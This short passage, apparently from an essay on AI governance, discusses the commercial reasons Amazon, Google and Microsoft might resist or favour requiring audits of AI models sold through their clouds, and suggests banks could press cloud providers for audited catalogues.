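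Amazon has reasons to hesitate before requiring audits of the AI models it sells, since it owns part of Anthropic and earns money from each sale. Google and Microsoft also develop their own models, and a rival could accuse them of using an audit rule to exclude its models. But cloud companies sell to banks and hospitals that must justify their choice of suppliers to regulators, and a catalogue of audited models would save those customers work. A worried bank might achieve more by asking its cloud provider for such a catalogue than by writing to Anthropic.
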